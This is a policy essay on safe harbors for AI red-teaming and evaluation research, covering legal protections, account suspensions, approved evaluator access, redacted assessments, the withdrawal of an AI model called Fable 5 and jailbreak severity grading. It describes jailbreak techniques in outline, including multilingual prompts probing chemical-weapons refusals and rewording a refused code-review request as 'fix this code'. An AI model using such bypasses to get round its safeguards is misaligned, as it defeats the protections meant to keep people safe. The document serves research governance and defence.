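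However, an appeal can help only if the provider thinks it made a mistake. log4j got the account back because OpenAI didn't prohibit reverse engineering. A researcher who jailbreaks ChatGPT without permission can lose an appeal even if a careful reviewer understands the project and sympathizes, because the rules forbid the work.

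## Safe harbors for good-faith research

Researchers whose work breaks the rules can't count on an appeal, so many of them want companies to change the rules. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who do research in good faith and follow stated conditions. A legal safe harbor protects against lawsuits, while a technical one protects against account suspensions and other restrictions. Companies have been much more willing to offer the legal kind, even though nearly all the punishments that AI researchers have reported are warnings and bans.

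### What security researchers won first

People who look for flaws in ordinary software worried about legal action long before AI researchers did, largely because of two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits and criminal charges against people who use a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company could therefore threaten legal action against someone who reported a flaw. In 2021, Missouri's governor threatened to prosecute a journalist who had told the state that its website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers.

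Over time, many companies decided they would rather learn about flaws from researchers than from criminals. They published vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outsiders what they may test and how to report what they find. The company promises not to sue, and in return the researcher usually keeps the details private for a set period, often 90 days, so that the company can fix the flaw.

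In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring computer fraud charges over good-faith security research. It defined this as studying a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to make people safer. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It may also leave out a lot of AI research. A jailbreak might count as a security flaw, but a chatbot's tendency to give worse advice to some groups probably wouldn't. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

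A dispute between Facebook and researchers at New York University showed why a promise not to sue may not be enough. The researchers were studying political advertising with volunteers, who installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the team stop collecting data this way. In August 2021, it closed the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools. Facebook said a Federal Trade Commission order required it to protect users' privacy, but an official at the commission replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook never sued the team, so a legal safe harbor would have made no difference.

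### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, asked AI companies for both kinds of promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), who all co-wrote the paper, then took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

The legal promise has four parts, because a company could attack a researcher in several ways:

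- The company won't bring a DMCA claim against a researcher for getting around its safeguards.
- It treats the research as authorized, which removes the basis for a computer fraud claim.
- It waives the terms of service that forbid the research, so that it can't sue for breach of contract.
- If someone else sues, it makes known that the researcher acted in good faith.

The paper gives two reasons to take the threat of lawsuits seriously. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The paper also cites a news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

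However, a company cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. Someone who tests whether an image model will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime if the model does so, even if its owner approved the test. The paper recommends that governments provide guidance on such cases and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors.

Under the technical promise, a company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith. It can't use possible harm to its business as a reason to restrict a project. It also offers independent and timely review of research proposals, lets people appeal suspensions, and reinstates researchers whom it has wrongly penalized.

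In exchange for safe harbor, researchers agree to test only the systems that the policy covers and to report flaws promptly. They usually also have to keep the details private for 90 days. They may not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If they come across such data by accident, they have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The paper's most important proposal is that the company should not decide alone whether a researcher has met these conditions. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, so a company could judge the motives of a researcher who had just embarrassed it.

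The paper suggests that universities and nonprofits could vouch for researchers. A university would receive its own API keys, give access to researchers it trusted, and answer for any misuse that the company traced to those keys. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for researchers who study Meta users' data. The paper proposes testing this through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers.

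This is attractive to a provider because a professor knows much more about a graduate student than an abuse team can learn from prompts. But a university that takes the blame for misuse may approve only the safest projects. The authors also concede that companies might choose very few partners or exclude their critics.

### What companies have promised

Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor for security research to also cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The paper called this the closest to a full legal safe harbor at any of the seven companies it reviewed, but said its scope was unclear.

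OpenAI's current documents are inconsistent about jailbreak research. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws, but its policy on cataloging vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and directs them to separate channels. Its usage policy still forbids unsolicited safety testing.

Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a flaw exists, CyberScoop reports. The company supports their right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing. The limit makes sense for someone who finds a way into a customer database, since one record proves the flaw exists, but it doesn't suit a researcher who wants to know how often a safeguard fails. One harmful answer proves that a jailbreak exists, but showing that it works on 5% of requests, or across many topics, takes hundreds of attempts.

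In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters agree not to sue good-faith researchers. They also agree to grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support them if others bring claims. The safe harbor covers tests of model behavior and attempts to bypass safety measures, which many older policies leave out.

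HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to this framework and to an older one for security research, also sets out three principles for a good policy. Protection should apply by default, even to work a researcher did before agreeing to any terms. The company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith. It also can't withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. If the two sides disagree, the guide refers them to common best practices, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

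HackerOne customers have to switch on the AI version of its safe harbor, whereas new programs get the security version automatically. Anthropic is a customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the AI version. Adopters can still choose which of their systems people may test.

The framework covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, which is a serious gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a bank adopts the framework for a customer assistant that runs on Claude. A researcher who jailbreaks the assistant has the bank's permission, but the prompts also go to Anthropic, which has not agreed to the test and could restrict the bank's account over it.

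Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing the models or publishing the results. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

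OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral signed this chapter. But the companies set the criteria for admitting evaluators, and someone who starts jailbreaking from an ordinary account without applying has a much weaker claim to protection.

These are the main promises side by side:

| Promise | Research it covers | Lawsuits | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Meta, early 2024 | Security flaws | Protection at the company's sole discretion | No promise |
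| OpenAI, early 2024 | Security flaws and some work on model safety | Protection, with unclear scope | No promise |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | Security flaws | No lawsuits or reports to the police | Limited exemption from site rules |
| HackerOne's AI framework | AI flaws, including safety bypasses | No lawsuits, and support if others sue | Limited exemption from terms of service |
| EU code of practice | Work by evaluators whom the company admits | No retaliation | No retaliation |

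IBM (2025) also has a written safe harbor, but it covers security research. Google, xAI and Mistral either prohibit jailbreak research or allow it only within their own programs or with written consent.

An exemption from the terms of service helps researchers because it removes the usual reason for a ban. But automated monitoring may still close a researcher's account, and the exemption doesn't oblige the company to reopen it by any particular date.

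Outside pressure on companies has also focused on legal action against researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Its safe-harbor question covers only a company's policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, so a company that bans every tester could still earn the point. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier questions about whether companies justify their penalties and hear appeals.

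*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside inspection of AI companies, recommends that safe harbors cover both lawsuits and suspensions. It points out that companies could publish such promises without waiting for a law. It also warns against a gap in which nobody is responsible for harm. Suppose a researcher leaves a working jailbreak on an unprotected server and a criminal copies it. A badly written safe harbor might excuse the researcher, and the company might blame the leak, so neither would pay for the harm.

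### The copyright exemption and a bill in Congress

The US Copyright Office can recommend exemptions from section 1201, and security researchers already have one. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. The chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the office to cover AI safety research as well.

The office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision, agreed. The office accepted that the research was important but found that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. That finding supports the argument for a technical safe harbor, because a company can close a researcher's account whether or not copyright law allows the research.

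The office considers new exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in October 2027. HackerOne still lists an exemption for AI research among the recommendations that its framework follows.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed organizations to assess how they handle catastrophic risks, and would give those organizations access to unredacted records. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes no protection for researchers without a license. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing of catastrophic risks, which might prevent states from passing some kinds of safe harbor of their own.

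### A safe harbor still allows monitoring

The 2024 proposal would limit how providers punish researchers but still let providers monitor them. Although its introduction says that companies should protect researchers' accounts from "moderation or suspension", and moderation could include blocking requests, researchers can't test a safeguard unless the provider leaves it on. The paper's detailed procedure also starts with the provider flagging an account, which would be hard to do without monitoring.

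A safe harbor may lead to closer monitoring of the researchers it protects. The paper suggests that researchers register each project in advance, giving their names, API key, institution, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to test. This would help a team whose accounts look like a coordinated attack. Ten students could list their accounts on one form, and if each account was then flagged five times, the provider would know why they were asking similar questions.

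The provider also learns from the same form which accounts belong to its critics. It could watch them more closely, or quietly give them stricter safeguards than the public gets. If registered accounts received a better classifier, a researcher might report that 1% of attacks succeed when 5% succeed on ordinary accounts. A provider that offers registration should therefore promise to give registered accounts the same model and safeguards as ordinary ones, unless the researcher agrees otherwise.

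### Deciding one claim

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a model still refuses questions about chemical weapons when people ask in less common languages. The student translates 30 questions into 20 languages and sends all 600 prompts in a week. The provider reviews accounts after 20 flags, and its classifier flags 90 of the prompts. In one language, the model starts to answer, and the student sends seven follow-up questions about quantities and temperatures.

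The appendix to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* sketches what would happen next:

1. The provider checks whether the student registered the project. If not, it can suspend the account.
2. If the student did register, the provider checks that the institution is a recognized one, that the flagged requests fit the stated topic and dates, and that the student hasn't broken the disclosure rules.
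3. If the student passes but the provider is still worried, it can suspend the account and send its reasons to the student's supervisor.
4. The student can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer. The provider can ask the department whether it stands behind the work. The paper suggests a deadline of, for example, 30 days.

The 600 translated prompts are easy to defend because they follow an obvious pattern and match the project. The seven follow-ups are much harder to defend. The student may have been checking whether the answer was real or nonsense to measure how serious the failure was, but someone trying to make the weapon would have asked the same questions.

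A reviewer could check whether the student had planned the follow-ups before the test. Seven in one language would fit a plan that allowed up to ten after every success, but would be too many if the plan called for two. The student could give the university a dated copy of the plan before starting, to show that it wasn't written afterward. Even then, the reviewer might reasonably restore the account but forbid further follow-ups on chemical weapons without a chemist's supervision.

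Nobody in this process has all the information. The supervisor knows the student but may know nothing about chemistry. The provider has the conversation but has a reputation to protect. The outside reviewer has the least at stake but can't judge the case without reading the conversation, which the student or the provider has to share.

The deadline matters a great deal to the student. In the earlier example of a $2,000 paper, losing the account for 30 days would cost about $1,600. If every good-faith appeal succeeded within those 30 days, the paper would be worth writing even if a suspension were certain.

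### Before the work, after the flag, or by an outside body

The paper's procedure combines registration with an appeal, but a provider could also let people claim protection only after a flag, or hand the decision to an outside body from the start. Each has its own weaknesses:

| | Registration before the work | Claim after a flag | Decision by an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it leaves out | People without a recognized institution, and those who find a flaw by accident | People who kept no records or are afraid to give their names | People whom the body doesn't know or whose language it can't read |
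| Speed | Slow to start, but quick once a flag appears | No delay at the start, then days or weeks without full access | Probably the slowest, unless the body has permanent staff |
| How an attacker might abuse it | Borrow a real affiliation, or steal a registered researcher's API key | Make a false claim to gain time | Forge documents, or look for the most lenient reviewer |

Registration would make a monitor's list of suspects much more useful. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 90 attackers and 1,800 testers. If 60% of those testers had registered, and 5% of the attackers had done so under false pretenses, the registered group would contain 1,080 testers and four or five attackers. Attackers would make up only 0.4% of that group.

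But the unregistered group would contain 720 testers and about 85 attackers, so attackers would make up about 10.6% of it, compared with 4.8% of the original list. Registration therefore makes everyone who didn't register look more suspicious, including hobbyists and people at universities the provider has never heard of.

The 2024 procedure and HackerOne's principles also conflict here. The procedure lets a provider suspend an unregistered account, while HackerOne wants protection to apply by default to anyone acting in good faith. HackerOne's rule is fairer to outsiders, and it makes sense when the test is harmless, such as getting a model to swear. For chemical weapons, where a single complete answer could be dangerous, it seems reasonable to expect people to register first. An outside body could then concentrate on disputed cases instead of reviewing every project.

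### Attackers who say they are researchers

One objection to safe harbors is that attackers will claim protection too. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on security research programs because fraudsters were exploiting them.

Supporters reply that protection under a safe harbor depends on a person's conduct, not their job title. The 2024 paper proposes judging people afterward by whether they obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, and *Frontier AI Auditing* takes the same view. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it for extortion would not qualify, whatever they told the provider. The 2024 paper concludes that a safe harbor would not make misuse easier.

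Waiting to act against a supposed researcher works well for lawsuits, because a company that discovers a year later that the person was selling jailbreaks can still sue, so it loses little by the delay. Waiting works less well for account restrictions, since an attacker who kept full access during a 30-day appeal might finish searching for a jailbreak long before the appeal was decided.

A user who claims to be doing good-faith research should not regain access to dangerous topics until someone has ruled on the claim, even if the rest of the account stays open. A false claim would then gain an attacker very little.

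The duty to report flaws also helps separate researchers from attackers, although an attacker could report a weak jailbreak and keep a better one. The provider's records make withholding a jailbreak riskier. If they show that an account broke the safeguards in three ways and its owner reported only one, the provider has good reason to ask about the other two. A provider without records would have to trust that the report was complete. In this respect, monitoring makes it easier to offer researchers protection.

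Researchers who find no flaws have nothing to report, so a provider can't treat the lack of a report as proof of bad faith. It could ask for a short note at the end of every registered project, whatever the result.

Researchers also need to know where to send a report. Longpre's next paper on the subject, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers how outsiders disclose flaws in AI systems. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then surveyed 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They found that many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so someone whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to fill out five different forms. If protection depends on disclosing flaws promptly, an honest researcher could lose it by reporting to only one of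 the five companies.

To reduce this burden, Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send a report to several companies and public databases at once. They developed it with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they still consider safe harbors essential.

Only three of the 12 systems surveyed accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects researchers who fear a ban, but it makes it hard for them to prove later that they disclosed the flaw. The new form lets people create and download a report without giving their identity or storing anything on the server. Someone who kept a copy and proof of when they sent it could use them to support a claim if the provider later suspended their account.

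## Approved access and the independence of outside evaluation

A provider can check who is testing and exempt only the people it approves, rather than protecting everyone who claims to be a researcher. It then knows who is sending the prompts, and why, before any are flagged. The drawback is that the provider chooses who tests its models and usually sees the results before the public does.

### Who gets approved

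Government testers have the most freedom. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used accounts exempt from bans to run its automated search for jailbreaks, which took at least 660,000 queries. If one query in 100 had raised a flag and the provider had closed each account after 20 flags, AISI would have lost at least 330 accounts.

AISI also tests some models before release. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that AISI had built a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably worked on a narrower range of requests.

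The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In June, Anthropic promised US government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help.

These arrangements depend on the company's consent. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, AISI. On December 3, a Foreign Office minister said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since AISI may test most leading models but not one that a company declines to submit.

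Verification programs serve a different group, people who need answers for their work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, which show what approval could unlock:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which Fable should always block.
- High-risk work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic said it would block it until it could better limit access to "known good actors".
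- Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable allows much of this but still blocks a large share as a precaution.
- Benign work, such as debugging and installing security updates, which Fable should allow.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Neither this access nor the company's verification programs give permission to attack the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's private testing campaigns come closer to giving that permission.

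Bug bounties and similar reporting programs are open to more people. On June 30, Anthropic launched one on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic invited researchers to submit jailbreaks they had discovered, but did not explain in its announcement how much testing they could do on an ordinary account to find one, or when they could publish it. A researcher would want to know both before starting, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization.

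### How choosing the testers affects the results

Suppose ten qualified teams would have success rates of 2%, 3%, 4% and so on up to 11% when attacking the same model. The average is 6.5%. If the provider invites only the three least successful teams, the published average will be 3%, even if every team reports honestly. Nobody would publish the 11% result, which matters most for safety because a determined attacker may be as good as the best team.

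This can happen even if a provider doesn't choose weak testers on purpose, because it may prefer people it already knows or whose methods it understands. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does set criteria for the company's evaluators. They must have expertise in testing frontier models, and they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. The update announced that Anthropic had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

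Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

Public criticism evidently doesn't always lead a provider to withdraw an evaluator's access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access later that year. But METR is the best-known organization of its kind, so dropping it would attract attention, whereas a provider could stop replying to a small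 university team without anyone noticing.

### When the provider sees the tests first

An evaluator who tests a model through the provider's service usually gives the provider a copy of every prompt. The provider can see which tests worked before the evaluator has analyzed them, and fix those cases before the results are published.

Quickly fixing the weaknesses an evaluator finds is good for users, but it can make the safeguards look better than they are. Suppose an evaluator writes 400 attacks and sends 200 of them, and 40 (20%) succeed. The provider trains a classifier on the successful ones, and when the evaluator repeats the test, none succeeds. The evaluator then sends the other 200, which the provider has never seen. If 36 (18%) succeed, the provider has blocked the known examples but barely reduced the underlying weakness. If only four succeed, the fix works much more generally.

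Evaluators can therefore protect themselves by holding back part of every test, though each held-back part works only once. They should also publish the rates from before and after the fix, because a reader who saw only the second rate would not know that the model had gone on sale with the flaw.

The provider may also influence the published text. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. Such a summary can be accurate, but its readers depend heavily on what the company chose to supply.

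### What invited testers gain

Approved testers can learn things that no outsider could from an ordinary account. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR could read the model's reasoning, which helps a tester understand why a model behaved as it did. An approved tester can also report a jailbreak straight to the engineers who can block it, without first persuading an abuse team to reopen an account.

Inviting fewer people also reduces the risk of leaks. As an invented example, suppose each team with access to an unreleased model has a 2% chance per year of a serious leak. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10% with five teams and about 64% with 50. Attackers do take an interest in evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 someone stole one of its API keys for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried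 to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

The leak argument is much weaker for tests of a model that is already public. A researcher who jailbreaks Fable from an ordinary account has no secrets to leak except the jailbreak. The risk of leaks gives providers good reason to restrict access to unreleased models and internal data, but it doesn't justify banning outsiders who test the public version.

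### METR's redacted assessment

METR's largest project at Anthropic shows that invited access can reveal a lot to an evaluator, though little of it may reach the public. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not jailbreaks. The speedup matters because a company whose models help build their successors could develop models faster than anyone can check them.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers from August 12 to October 29, 2026. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models itself.

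Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. One benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This made the other evidence, most of which Anthropic removed, very important.

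METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

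Because of the notice, readers know that the published evidence is incomplete, but they still can't check the conclusion. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Even so, METR told the public things it would not otherwise have known, and that an outsider could not have found with a ChatGPT or Claude account. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's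 models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Members of the British Parliament then tried to see the missing evidence, but Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The same day, Byrne (2026), the chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked for a confidential copy by December 11, pointing out that a reason not to publish information isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private.

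Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later subject may have been more commercially sensitive, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be useful to its competitors.

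Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on the private judgment of evaluators, even honest and capable ones. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so evaluators have no standard to check a company's work against. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find mistakes in the reasoning or use the evidence to develop a standard.

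Evaluations of jailbreaks should be easier to publish. A team can withhold the text of its attacks, since criminals could use it, and still report how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, on which topics, and how detailed the answers were. Readers could learn most of what they need from those results. Redacting them too would protect the provider's reputation more than the public.

### Fable 5's withdrawal and return

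Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The US government, AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

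On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. In a statement, Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

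Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

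The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. Officials thought Amazon had reached parts of Mythos, the powerful model underneath Fable, that threatened national security. One told Axios that other companies' models didn't worry them in the same way because none was above the level of Mythos. On this view, even a small gap in the safeguards was alarming because it could expose Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

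Anthropic replied that the gap was not dangerous because the technique had unblocked only requests in the safety margin, the probably harmless ones that its classifiers block as a precaution. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to guess which report the decision was based on. It later tested the report's examples on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

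Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes Moussouris's description of what the researchers did:

1. They collected open-source code with publicly known flaws, and some new code in which they had planted flaws.
2. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues. Fable refused.
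3. They asked the models to "fix this code" instead.
4. In several steps, and with manual work, they turned the output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

Moussouris denied that this was a bypass, because programmers need a model that can fix flaws and test the repairs. That seems to go a little too far. Fable refused to look for flaws, then helped the researchers deal with them once the request was reworded, which is a bypass in the narrow sense. But the evidence supports Moussouris and Anthropic on the more important question of harm. If eight other models could produce the only exploit in the report, blocking it in Fable would hardly slow an attacker down. Anthropic tested those models itself and had an interest in the result, though Amazon or the government could have repeated the tests with the same examples.

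On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, the Miami Herald reported.

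The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable would resist others. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Moussouris is right that the technique consisted of ordinary defensive work, Anthropic got its model back partly by making it worse at that work.

### Grading jailbreaks

In June, there was no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon finding was an emergency. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

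A jailbreak gets points for how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for instance if the problem will take a long time to fix. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

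That rule would probably have settled the matter, going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. Anyone can type "fix this code", so the technique would score highly for ease of discovery. But if other available models could do the same things, the gain in capability would be zero, and the other scores wouldn't count.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used all over the internet that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been very serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

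The moving baseline makes sense for a single model, but it could hide a problem that several models share. Suppose three companies release equally capable models, and the same jailbreak works on all three. Each company could cite the other two models as existing tools and score the jailbreak zero, although attackers could do nothing comparable before the models came out. The scale would need to exclude other jailbroken models from the comparison.

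Under the draft, a jailbreak technique also gets no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and publishing it raises the score. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate risk, but it lets a provider blame researchers for making a jailbreak more severe by publishing it.

CNAS proposed its own criteria in June. They overlap with Anthropic's but apply beyond cybersecurity:

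| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Gain over existing tools | How much harm it could cause, and whether people could already get it |
| How widely does it work? | Number of attack tasks and targets | One prompt, one subject or several subjects |
| Does it work in long tasks? | No separate score | Single messages, conversations or extended work by an agent |
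| How much effort does an attack take? | Separate score | No separate score |
| Who can get the technique? | Ease of finding it | From one expert team to anyone who reads a public prompt |

The larger difference is who evaluates the jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack, try variants, test it on models from different companies, judge its severity and share the findings within the government. Depending on the results, the response could range from asking the provider to block one technique, to limiting access to verified users, to taking the model offline. If attackers had already gained a dangerous ability, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defenses.

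If officials had used this process on June 12 to try the Amazon prompts on GPT-5.5 before sending the order, they could have learned within hours whether Fable was unusual. Testing several models would also catch jailbreaks that work on models from different companies, which no single provider is well placed to investigate.

But CNAS would also have the agencies authorize public disclosure. An independent researcher might then need permission from the government as well as from the provider, and the agencies might take months to decide. The NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so it might want to keep a useful jailbreak secret. Much of this risk would go away if the agencies had a fixed deadline for each decision, after which the researcher could publish a summary that left out the attack itself.

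### Reporting a jailbreak after Fable

Amazon was already one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners when Amazon's report reached the White House. A provider therefore can't always control a finding or keep a disagreement private just because it approved the access. A partner as large as Amazon can call senior officials, but a doctoral student with the same result would probably have to send it to the provider and wait.

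Testers can make a false alarm less likely by including comparisons. A report should show what the model refused, what it did once the tester reworded the request, and what weaker models do with the same prompts. It should also state how many attempts the tester made and how much work the output needed before it was useful. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers tried more than one Claude model. But officials treated the finding as a danger specific to Mythos, and a test on other companies' models might have changed their minds.

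The severity of a finding should also determine who the tester tells first. The usual 90 days of confidentiality suit a minor jailbreak, which the provider can fix alone, but would be far too long for one that gave criminals a working attack on hospitals, because the government may need to warn the hospitals the same day. In a borderline case, the tester could send the same written report to the provider and CAISI at the same time, so that both can read the evidence rather than rely on a phone call about it.

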